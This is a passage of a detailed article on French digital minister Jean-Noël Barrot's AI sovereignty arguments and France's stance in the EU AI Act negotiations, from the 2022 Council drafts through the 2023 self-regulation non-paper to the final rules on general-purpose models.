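# Jean-Noël Barrot on AI sovereignty and France's position on the EU AI Act

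## Barrot's first positions on AI and the draft AI Act, July 2022 to May 2023

Jean-Noël Barrot (born 1983) is a French economist and politician who was digital minister from 4 July 2022 to 11 January 2024, while the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. He argued for AI sovereignty, meaning that France and Europe should have their own AI models rather than depend on foreign ones. When he first spoke about ChatGPT, between February and May 2023, he defended the draft Act and wanted lawmakers to strengthen it. By late 2023, however, France was using the sovereignty argument to resist strict rules on the models themselves.

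Barrot was an academic economist before he entered politics. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2013 to 2017 and then at HEC Paris, a business school, and worked on finance, production networks and public support for business, according to *Jean-Noël Barrot*, a speaker's biography from the World AI Cannes Festival. He entered the National Assembly in 2017, and from December 2018 to July 2022 he was general secretary of the Democratic Movement (MoDem), a centrist party allied with President Emmanuel Macron. As digital minister he held the junior rank of minister delegate under Bruno Le Maire, whose title covered the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty". His predecessor, Cédric O, had left office in May 2022. Barrot took over European affairs on 8 February 2024 and became foreign minister on 21 September 2024.

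### How the draft AI Act worked

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It aimed to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The top level consisted of outright bans, for instance on social scoring by governments and on systems that manipulate people against their free will, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes proposal for regulating AI*. High-risk uses, such as those in medical devices or hiring, stayed legal, but the provider had to meet documentation, testing and human oversight requirements before selling the system. Pingen (2021) gave examples of the two lower levels: chatbots, which were subject to minimum transparency requirements, and spam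 filters, which were subject to no obligations.

The same software could therefore fall under quite different rules depending on its use. A language model that writes dialogue for a video game would carry almost no duties, while the same model ranking job applicants would carry many. This works well enough for a product with one purpose, but badly for what people in the 2023 debate called a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other companies can adapt to many uses, like the models behind ChatGPT. (The Council's 2022 drafts used the term "general-purpose AI system", and the final Act uses "general-purpose AI model".) The maker of such a model doesn't know everything its customers will do with it, and a customer who puts it to a high-risk use may know very little about how it was made. The Commission's four levels did not settle who was responsible for the result.

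The Commission's proposal goes to the elected Parliament and the Council of member states' ministers, which legislate on an equal footing, as the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* notes. Each adopts its own position, which in the Council is called a general approach. Negotiators for both then meet the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to agree on a single text, which both institutions must approve. A national minister like Barrot can influence the law when the Council forms its general approach and during the trilogues, when governments decide what they will accept.

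### The general approach of December 2022

France had already influenced the draft Act before Barrot took office. It held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in the first half of 2022, and Cédric O presented the French priorities to members of Parliament that February. Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk of crowding* reported a concern that European companies' systems might lose out. The concern about European industry therefore predated both ChatGPT and Barrot's appointment.

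The French chair nonetheless proposed direct duties for general-purpose AI. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use, including open-source systems. Providers would have had to manage risks and data quality, write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and help the companies building on their systems to comply. They could have assessed their own compliance. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, so a European start-up would have avoided duties that applied to a large American company. A provider could also avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

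The country holding the Council presidency drafts for all the member governments, so this text is weak evidence of what France itself wanted. It does show that the Council was considering direct duties months before ChatGPT appeared.

The Czech chair, which followed, chose a slower route. Under the final compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but no longer directly. The Commission would first hold a consultation and carry out a detailed impact assessment, then specify how the requirements applied in an implementing act, a piece of secondary law that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. The drafters explained that this would let governments "keep the final say". In effect, the Council agreed that makers of general-purpose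 AI should have duties but put off deciding how heavy these would be.

Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected to this because it considered the question too important to companies to be left outside the legislative process. Parliament later took a different approach, with separate requirements for foundation models, according to a note by the Council of the EU.

The member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send the text to ministers without changes. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the ministers adopted the text on 6 December. Governments had therefore settled their common position on general-purpose AI before most of their citizens had used any. DW reported during the later debate that it was unclear whether the Act would cover a product like ChatGPT.

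In September the Council of the EU (2022) removed "sovereignty", Barrot's favourite word, from the draft AI Act's article on technical standards. It replaced "digital sovereignty" with "open strategic autonomy", explaining that it had already approved the second term elsewhere. The change may have been only for consistency.

### ChatGPT: neither a ban nor a moratorium

In his first widely reported comment on ChatGPT, Barrot told the radio station France Info on 20 February 2023 that it was a fascinating tool but for now only an "approximate parrot", according to EFE's *ChatGPT, un loro aproximado para el responsable francés de Transición Digital*. He wanted schools to bring such tools into their teaching gradually. He warned of dangers including discrimination and manipulation, and said the coming EU regulation would define the responsibility of those who create AI systems. He added that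 France had to master such technologies rather than simply be subjected to them.

He used that last phrase again on 5 April in the National Assembly. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist deputy, asked whether the government had a strategy to keep France sovereign and competitive in AI. Barrot cited the national strategy that Macron had launched in 2018: 1.5 billion euros, four research institutes, 500 more doctoral students and 190 university chairs. Saulignac then revealed that ChatGPT had written the whole question. According to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, he told Barrot that he had just answered "the 578th deputy" (the Assembly has 577). Saulignac added that the machine had left out security, freedom and democracy. He said that the EU's legislative process was too slow and that the pause some technology leaders were demanding was illusory.

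Barrot said he had expected the second half of the question. He answered that Europe would soon be the first democracy with a framework for AI, which would specify which uses were forbidden, which required transparency declarations and audits, and which were unrestricted. This was a fair summary of the Commission's proposal, but it dealt with rules about uses. It did not address what obligations the maker of a general-purpose system, such as the one that had composed the question, would have.

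In an interview with the newspaper *La Tribune* the same month, Barrot agreed that ChatGPT did not respect privacy law but answered "non" when asked whether France should follow Italy in banning it. The Italian data protection authority had just blocked ChatGPT for breaches of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Techzine's *French Digital Minister*, which drew on a report in *Politico*, quotes him describing a wave of "technophilia", in which ChatGPT was expected to solve all the world's problems, followed by a wave of technophobia, with calls for a moratorium or a ban. "Neither position is correct", he said. He argued that France should first master the technology and then frame it so that it complied with society's principles.

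In any case, the decision belonged to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, not to Barrot. On 13 April, the CNIL opened a procedure on five complaints about ChatGPT, one of them from a member of parliament (Blocman, 2023, *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*).

Barrot thought that ChatGPT broke the law but should stay available, and on 9 May 2023 he told the Assembly's committee on culture and education what he thought should happen instead of a ban. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot, ministre délégué chargé de la transition numérique* (2023), is the fullest record of his own words from this period. He split the Italian complaint into two problems. The first was how OpenAI stored its users' data, which was easy to correct and which the company had partly corrected. The second was the personal data in the huge samples used to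 train a model, a problem nobody had solved.

His argument on this second part was about sovereignty. He said that if Europeans wanted to develop such tools themselves instead of borrowing them from other powers, they had to find a way to reconcile large datasets with the GDPR. He thought a "rigorist" reading that forbade AI development in Europe made no sense. He wanted both technical solutions and changes to the rules, since the GDPR was older than generative AI. This is the earliest case in these records of Barrot citing the need for European models as a reason not to apply an EU law strictly. He did not yet extend the argument to the AI Act.

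### The case for European models

He had made the positive case three weeks earlier, on 17 April, at the Club des Echos, a business debating club. *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023), a summary by Wavestone, the consultancy that co-organised the event, reports that Barrot called it indispensable for France and Europe to acquire their own AI models. The surviving text is not a transcript, so the wording may be Wavestone's, but the content fits what he said elsewhere.

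Barrot described AI as a technology for accessing knowledge. In his view, ChatGPT gives its users a version of what humanity knows that is based on its designers' view of the world. If people increasingly learn about the world through such systems, the designers influence what those people take to be true or important. He therefore argued that French language and culture should have a place in these systems. He also argued that France and Europe should be able to exploit the technology without depending on non-European powers.

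These are two arguments, and they support different policies. The cultural argument is about what a model contains, so an American company could partly address it by training on more French text, and a German model would not address it just by being European. The argument from dependence is about who controls the model, so adding French text to an American product would not address it. Barrot used "France" and "Europe" interchangeably, which is easier to defend for dependence than for culture. The summary also doesn't specify what a foreign supplier might do that France should fear.

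At the May hearing, Barrot said that three companies held 70% of the cloud computing market and used unfair practices to make French and European firms dependent on them, which he called a problem of sovereignty. His concern there was commercial lock-in, and he was not asking to keep foreign companies out. Souveraine Tech's *Newsletter n56* (2023) quotes him as saying on 6 March that French companies had priority but foreign ones were welcome "if they respect our principles".

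Developing domestic AI models also costs money. Barrot told the club that France could finance start-ups in their early stages but, unlike the United States, had few funds large enough to help them grow. He cited a European initiative for funds of more than a billion euros each, with 4 billion committed by then, and a French scheme that had raised 6 billion from insurers for venture capital. None of this was specific to AI. Mistral AI, which soon became the best-known French model developer, was only just being founded.

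### Regulation and innovation

Associations of start-ups and investors were already warning that tougher AI rules would slow development. Barrot told the Club des Echos that regulation and innovation were compatible, and gave three examples. He said EU rules on crypto-assets had created trust and a uniform market, which led American firms to take an interest in Europe after the exchange FTX collapsed. The Digital Markets Act, which bans certain unfair practices by the largest platforms, would open the market to newcomers. Regulatory sandboxes let companies test a product for a limited time without the usual rules.

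The evidence is weaker than it looks. The crypto example is about attracting American firms, which is nearly the opposite of ending dependence on them. Sandboxes help innovators by suspending regulation, so they hardly show that regulation does no harm. The Digital Markets Act is the strongest of the three examples, but it binds only a few very large companies, most of them American, and not their European challengers. Duties on AI models would also bind European developers, unless the law exempted them, as the French draft of May 2022 had done for small firms.

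At this stage Barrot wanted legislation beyond the AI Act. He said at the club that the Act only partly answered the questions AI raised, and that further laws would have to deal with copyright and with the training of models on personal data. He thought artists and journalists should be paid when their work is used to train an algorithm or goes into new content. He told the committee in May that he had made this case to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in January, and that Altman had agreed. Barrot argued that payment was both fair and efficient, because creators who earn nothing will stop making their work available for training. He explained that the "approximate parrot" jibe had also been about copyright. If the EU negotiations failed, France might put some of the provisions into national law ahead of the rest of Europe.

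He described the AI Act to the committee much as he had in April. It would ban the use of AI for general surveillance of populations, require transparency and audits in fields like health and transport, and leave AI unrestricted in video games. The negotiators were now also addressing questions that ChatGPT had raised, such as copyright, privacy and disinformation, and he hoped that lawmakers would "strengthen" the text to provide every guarantee needed for trust. Asked at the end of the session what the government wanted from the regulation, he answered that France had negotiated to protect users of AI systems while making sure that companies could develop them in Europe. He called the second aim a matter of sovereignty but did not say which aim should take priority if they conflicted.

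## The dispute over Parliament's rules for generative models, June to October 2023

On 14 June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act with direct duties for the makers of foundation models. The vote was 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. Five weeks earlier, Barrot had told deputies that he hoped lawmakers would strengthen the Act, but he thought this version went too far. The first trilogue began that night, which Meyer (2023) called extraordinary in *Europe’s A.I. Act enters the final stretch*.

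### What Article 28b required

Parliament put the new duties in Article 28b, which Certifico reproduces along with the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. They applied before a model went on the market, and it made no difference whether the provider sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

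- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
- train only on datasets whose suitability and possible biases it had examined;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and test for them with the help of independent experts;
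- measure energy use and, once technical standards existed, reduce it;
- write documentation and instructions for the companies building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to make clear that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Meyer thought the summary could be hard for companies that had scraped the internet indiscriminately to produce.

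Article 28b had no exemption for small firms, so a start-up with a dozen employees would have had the same duties as Google. The draft that the French presidency of the Council proposed in May 2022 had included such an exemption.

### Barrot's objections

On 7 June, a week before the vote, Barrot answered a question about AI in the National Assembly. According to the Assembly's record, he spoke of an "ardente obligation", a pressing duty, to see generative models developed in France and Europe in the coming months. He said the technology must not end up with powerful private interests on which Europe would depend, and he wanted tools "forged in the fire" of French language and culture. Most of his answer was about French mathematicians and public funding. On regulation, he said only that the government was seeking a fair balance between protecting citizens and encouraging innovation, and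 he did not criticise Parliament.

AI Business' *France* reports that in an interview with *Politico*, also before the vote, Barrot called Parliament's position "excessive" and warned that it could prevent European companies from developing systems like ChatGPT. He spoke again of a "pressing obligation" to develop European models, so as not to depend on foreign ones "in the years and decades to come". He had already cited the need for European models in May, when he argued against a strict reading of the GDPR.

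He explained his reasoning on 15 June at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. In the recording, VivaTech's *Digital Sovereignty*, he repeated that regulation and innovation are compatible, and added that clear responsibilities encourage people to adopt a new technology. Buyers will hesitate, he said, if an AI system in a car or a hospital might kill people and nobody knows who is liable. He praised the Council's version for settling this by basing duties on how a system is used. Parliament, he said, had put generative models under the same constraints as the most sensitive systems, whatever their final use. He feared this would slow European development over the next few months, and promised to "push back" in the negotiations.

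The praise for clarity is hard to reconcile with the general approach, which had left the Commission to settle the duties for general-purpose AI later. The AI Act also would not have decided who pays when someone gets hurt. The law firm Kramer Levin notes that a separate proposal dealt with civil liability.

### Were these the high-risk rules?

Barrot was right that Article 28b applied whatever the final use. Even a model that only wrote dialogue for video games would have fallen under it. But he was wrong that the constraints were the same. Parliament stated in a recital that the duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems", and the two lists differ:

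| Duty in Parliament's text | High-risk AI system | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction, data governance, cybersecurity | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management system | Yes | Yes, with room to experiment |
| Registration in an EU database | Yes | Yes |
| Specific human oversight measures | Yes | No |
| Automatic logs, for at least six months | Yes | No |
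| Formal conformity assessment and CE marking before sale | Yes | No |

The overlap is large enough that a minister might understandably speak loosely. Lawyers also disagreed about the text. Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) described Parliament's version as conceptually the same approach as the Commission's original. Fieldfisher, another law firm, called the obligations for foundation models "extremely far-reaching and complex". Parliament conceded in a recital that expertise in assessing such models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development. A better objection than Barrot's is therefore that developers would have had to demonstrate, before release, qualities that nobody yet had a settled way to measure.

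The Council's text relied more directly on the high-risk rules, since it would have extended some of them to general-purpose systems. In a later note, the Council described both institutions' articles as attempts to distribute responsibilities among companies more fairly. So the disagreement was mostly over how heavy developers' duties should be and who should set them.

Parliament's lead negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their side promised to "fight to protect our position" in the talks with the Council, according to the press release in BIA's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. Their case, set out in the recitals, was that only the developer can deal with some risks. A company that buys access to a model to rank job applicants can test its answers, but cannot inspect the training data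 or retrain the model to remove a bias. If the law binds only that company, the company is responsible for defects it can't fix. Parliament also pointed to the imbalance of power between the developer and its customers.

I find this persuasive for training data, testing and documentation, all of which the developer controls.

It is weaker for the duty to reduce foreseeable risks to democracy, which depend heavily on what customers do with the model. Parliament accepted elsewhere in its text that the organisations using a high-risk system are "best placed to understand" how they will use it.

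The argument also bears on sovereignty. Barrot counted 600 French AI start-ups in his answer of 7 June, and few companies anywhere were training foundation models. Article 28b might have burdened European developers of these models, but it would have given their European customers, and French start-ups building on American models, better documentation and more help from their suppliers.

### Copyright, disinformation and privacy

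Barrot thought the Act too strict, but in the *Politico* interview he also faulted it for leaving out intellectual property, disinformation and privacy. AI Business replied that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, would soon cover disinformation. Parliament's proposed summary of training material partly addressed copyright, since it would have helped authors find out whether a developer had used their work.

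These complaints are hard to reconcile with his objection to rules that apply whatever the final use. Developers copy books, articles and personal data when they train a model, before any customer uses it, so a law that classifies only uses cannot address either the copyright or the personal data problem. Barrot therefore wanted some duties on the models themselves while opposing others, and he did not explain how to distinguish them. The copyright question was also unresolved in France, where a bill to regulate AI through copyright appeared on 12 September, according to Kramer Levin.

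### Mistral AI and the public money

At VivaTech, Barrot summed up French policy as "investing massively, regulating smartly". Macron had announced the investment in talent, data and computing power from the same stage a day earlier. Kramer Levin puts the new AI budget at 500 million euros. Macron also warned at the fair that Europe might invest much less than the United States and China, fail to create leading companies and yet "decide to start with regulation".

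Barrot gave Mistral AI as his example of what France could achieve. He said its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had taken a doctorate in France, gained experience at Google DeepMind and come back to start a company. He added that Mistral had just raised Europe's largest ever seed round (a start-up's first substantial investment), and that he had "great hopes" for talent returning in this way.

The idea for a French AI venture predated ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) traces it to the summer of 2022, when the entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve pitched a non-profit with state backing to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. Samuelian-Werve later teamed up with Mensch and two engineers from Meta, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, and they dropped the non-profit plan. The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* reports that Mistral's seed round raised 105 million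 euros and valued the company at more than 260 million. The Paris office of Lightspeed, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round, and the French public investment bank Bpifrance took part.

At the end of June, Mistral's three founders joined about 160 European executives in signing an open letter against the proposed law. The Irish Times found their signatures surprising, because Mistral had promised to comply with the Act and to train only on publicly available data, which might have given it an advantage over American rivals. But the founders had a commercial reason to object, because Mistral planned to release its models as open source and Article 28b covered open-source models.

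### Cédric O and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Barrot's predecessor, Cédric O, was among Mistral's co-founders. He advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In July 2022 he founded the company Nopeunteo, of which he is the sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through it he became a shareholder in Mistral in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre, lists him as a "non-executive co-founder" and as a member of the national committee of experts on AI.

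The High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), which polices conflicts of interest, had barred him for three years from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. If the ban began when he left government, it covered all of 2023. He still took part publicly in the debate, saying in June that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence" of European large language models. AI Business quoted him and identified him only as a former digital minister.

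The centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly later raised the matter at government question time. PYMNTS reports that she said, "We know that Cédric O and Mistral influenced the French government's position", and referred to O's "spectacular enrichment". Barrot denied the allegations and pointed to the HATVP's role in preventing conflicts of interest. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O, which is not a finding against him.

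O's stake in Mistral, his public affairs work for it, his seat on an expert committee and Barrot's public support for the company are all matters of record. Morin-Desailly's accusation is true only if the government also took its position, or hardened it, at the request of O or Mistral. The similarity of their arguments does not establish this, and the timing fits more than one explanation. Barrot made his case for European models on 17 April 2023, eleven days before Mistral's founding, and France had worried about the Act's effect on European companies since early 2022, when O was the minister. But Barrot went from wanting a stronger Act to calling Parliament's version "excessive" in the same few weeks that Mistral raised its money. Parliament also settled its text in those weeks, which gave him a reason to object without prompting.

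### What O and Mensch told the 2026 inquiry

In May 2026 both men testified under oath to a National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested to O that his position had shifted as he moved from government to Mistral. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he replied that it had not changed by "one iota", and that the provisions he had publicly criticised entered the Act only in September 2023. That date cannot be right for Article 28b, which he had attacked in June. It may fit the idea of special rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Article 28b had no such rules, and he criticised the idea at length in the hearing.

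O objected that such rules regulate a technology rather than its uses. He said the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain answered that a hammer does not decide where to strike. O did favour strict rules for high-risk uses, including AI products for children, which his new company makes.

Mensch had appeared the day before. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records him describing the danger of dependence more specifically than Barrot had in 2023. He said a foreign supplier could cut off access, which would matter most for defence. He did not think Europe could compete without foreign suppliers, but he wanted it to have enough technology of its own to bargain with them. He put the venture capital funds' share of Mistral at less than 30%, and said he would gladly have taken European funds if there had been any.

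Mensch said that five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 employees worked on compliance. He called this manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company, and argued that regulation favours large firms because they can absorb the cost and pay more lobbyists. But the heaviest burden he named was the lack of a single European market, with different labour and tax rules in every country. O named a shortage of private capital as the first obstacle to European sovereignty.

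Their testimony counts against the claim that AI rules were the main obstacle for European developers, especially since both men had good reason to complain about those rules. But it is a poor test of Article 28b, because Mistral in 2026 faced a different final text and had far more money. In 2023 the company had about fifteen people besides its founders, and a compliance team of five would have been more than a quarter of the company.

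## The self-regulation proposal and the final compromise, November 2023 to May 2024

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed governing foundation models through codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The final AI Act instead contains binding rules for these models, though the rules for all but the largest are lighter than Parliament had wanted. Barrot was digital minister at the time of the proposal and when negotiators reached a deal in December, but he had left the post by the time France accepted the deal.

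### Barrot at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Le Grip (2023), in *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*, names Bruno Le Maire and Barrot as France's representatives. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration on the need for a global effort to make AI safe. France announced that it would host the next summit but did not give a date.

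In a press release quoted by Fox News, Barrot called international cooperation on security "a crucial issue for the years to come" and said it was natural for France to host. Le Maire said in the same release that "certain developments and uses of AI pose security risks". He saw risks in both how companies develop AI and how people use it, but his government took a narrower view later that month.

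### The breakdown of the talks

Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, was seeking a compromise with Parliament, and the two sides were converging on a tiered system with stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to the researcher Jascha Bareis's Verfassungsblog article *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), developers of these models would have had to test them for weaknesses before release and let outsiders audit them afterwards.

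The talks broke down on 10 November because France, Germany and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the opposition started with France, Germany and Italy then supported it, and the whole law was at risk.

On 15 November, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* that the negotiators could resolve the issue by leaving foundation models out of the text and letting a future AI body and implementing acts deal with them. The governments had done much the same in their general approach of December 2022, but Benifei did not want to delegate the question.

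On the same day, Constance Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, told the National Assembly's European affairs committee that rules for foundation models should be based on proven risks. She feared that excessive constraints so early in the supply chain would prevent an AI industry from emerging. She also said the EU needed an AI regulation because self-regulation could not have given companies legal certainty across the single market. Three days later, the French government proposed self-regulation for foundation models.

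### What the three governments proposed

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a non-paper by Italy, France and Germany of 18 November 2023, called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document that every developer would have to publish for each foundation model, explaining what the model could do and its limits. As examples of its contents, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and tests in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

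A European governance body "could" write guidelines and "could" check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period of a defined length. If developers then repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others had reported, the authorities would analyse the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies before the EU could set up a system of sanctions. The codes were also meant to secure models against abuse, but the passage on sanctions mentions only breaches of transparency.

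The governments also rejected the two-tier approach, even though a law that burdened only the largest models would have fallen mainly on American companies. According to The Decoder, their reason was that customers might trust smaller European providers less if a code bound only the major ones. This concern is reasonable, but it assumes that rules can help a company sell its models. Barrot had made the same point at VivaTech in June, saying that clear responsibilities encourage adoption.

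A parliamentary official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Apple, Google, Ericsson and SAP were among the signatories of a letter supporting it, according to GZERO Media. Apple and Google's support shows that American companies expected to benefit from a policy that France justified partly by the need to compete with them, though this does not make the proposal bad for Europe.

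### Whether to regulate uses or the technology

In the non-paper, Italy, France and Germany argued that the risks of AI come from how people apply it, not from the technology itself. They therefore wanted the AI Act to regulate applications, including general-purpose systems built for specific tasks, and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had made a similar argument two days before the non-paper. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware and protect their networks without regulating the language. He said that a foundation model is a more abstract way of programming a computer, and that nothing in its behaviour justifies treating it differently.

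The comparison with C works for deliberate misuse, because a model's developer cannot foresee every fraud someone might commit with it, just as the designers of C could not foresee every virus. It works less well for defects in the model itself. A C program does what its programmer wrote, and a competent programmer can inspect it, but a company building on a foundation model inherits biases that, as Parliament had argued, it cannot remove.

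Fourteen AI specialists made this second point in *Le Monde* on 27 November. They wrote in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) that even the designers of foundation models do not understand precisely how they work. If the law bound almost only the companies building on the models, European manufacturers in fields such as aviation, cars and health could bear sole responsibility for faults in products they had bought. The signatories also argued that compliance would serve European model developers as a label of trust and a competitive advantage.

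This was a sovereignty argument against the French position, because weak duties for developers would leave the many European companies that use foundation models more dependent on their suppliers. The claim about a competitive advantage is more speculative. Customers may value a trust label, but a new company has to pay for compliance before it has many customers.

In a harsher criticism published by Verfassungsblog on 5 December, Bareis wrote that the proposal would move the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. He also said it provided for no external check or sanctions mechanism, which overstates the case because the non-paper allowed for both without guaranteeing either. He listed Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha alongside Meta and Alphabet as companies with the necessary infrastructure, although Mistral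 was seven months old. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* objected to the phrase "mandatory self-regulation", since a rule is either mandatory or self-imposed.

A deeper problem with the French position came from Barrot's own case for European models. He had argued in April 2023 that ChatGPT reflects its designers' view of the world. If so, the designers shape the product in an important way before anyone uses it, and the technology is not neutral. Mensch made a similar point to the 2026 inquiry, telling deputies that AI shapes language, ethics and cultural representations, and that his company's models "have a certain politics", according to the Assemblée nationale. Nobody would say that of the programming language C. One can accept that models have cultural effects and still oppose regulating them, but the reason has to be the cost or difficulty of regulation,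 not that the risks arise only in use.

### Barrot's part in the proposal

The non-paper does not name any minister, and there seems to be no public record of Barrot commenting on it. He probably supported the proposal, since he was digital minister in a government that put its name to it and he had promised in June to "push back" against Parliament's rules. But there is no evidence that he wrote it or decided on it. Le Maire was his senior minister, and Macron took a close interest in the subject.

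On 5 December, the day before the final trilogue, Barrot told reporters that the two sides were moving closer, according to Reuters' *More talks required on AI rules even if there is a deal* (2023). He said they still disagreed on general-purpose AI and on biometric surveillance, the use of AI to identify people by their faces or other physical traits. "I don't want us to rush", he said, adding that another trilogue would be fine.

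By early December, France was more isolated. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 4 December that France still wanted "regulated self-regulation" while other countries were somewhat more flexible. Spain was confident it could bring all three governments back to the Council's common position.

### The December deal

As Barrot had predicted, the negotiators needed more than one night. They began on 6 December, stopped after 22 hours, resumed the next day and finished late on 8 December. They had provisionally agreed on foundation models in the first session, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out*. The result was close to the Commission's draft compromise between the Spanish tiers and the codes of conduct. The negotiators kept both, but the codes would supplement the rules rather than replace them.

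The deal also changed the terminology. Clifford Chance's *The EU's AI Act* (2023) notes that it centred on "general-purpose AI models" rather than the narrower notion of foundation models. Under the Act as adopted, every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give information to the companies building on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

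A provider that releases its model openly, including its parameters, under a free licence is exempt from the first two requirements but must still meet the two on copyright and training content. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

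The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The usual way to estimate the number is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about a twelfth of the threshold. A model of that size would reach the threshold if it were trained on roughly 24 trillion tokens.

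The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins. But computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and it does not depend on who uses the model or why. The Act therefore lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

Cédric O, Barrot's predecessor and a Mistral co-founder, criticised the rule at the 2026 inquiry for treating powerful models alike whether Météo-France uses them to study clouds or someone else uses them to recommend cat videos. His example works only if Météo-France uses a general-purpose model, because these rules don't cover a model that can only forecast the weather, however much computation it took. He also said, according to the Assemblée nationale, that a developer above the threshold must seek authorisation, but it only has to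 notify the Commission, a much lighter obligation.

The deal differed from the non-paper on almost every point:

| | Non-paper of November 2023 | AI Act as agreed and adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Main instrument | Codes of conduct | Binding rules, with codes to help providers comply |
| Documentation | Model card | Technical documentation, information for customers, summary of training content |
| Tiers | One | Two |
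| Open-source models | Not mentioned | Lighter duties below the threshold |
| Supervision | A body that could check model cards | An AI Office within the Commission |
| Sanctions | None at first, perhaps later | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |

France therefore lost the argument about principle, since the Act regulates models whatever their final use, which Barrot had objected to in June. France did better on how demanding the duties were. Parliament's Article 28b would have imposed the same duties on every foundation model developer, open-source or not. The final Act reserved most of the heavier duties, such as evaluating models and reducing risks, for models with systemic risk. Oddly, smaller developers got this relief through the two tiers that France had opposed.

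France also got something like the initial period without sanctions it had proposed. The duties for new general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their providers until August 2026. The Act set an end date for this delay, whereas the non-paper might never have led to fines.

### Barrot's condition and Macron's criticism

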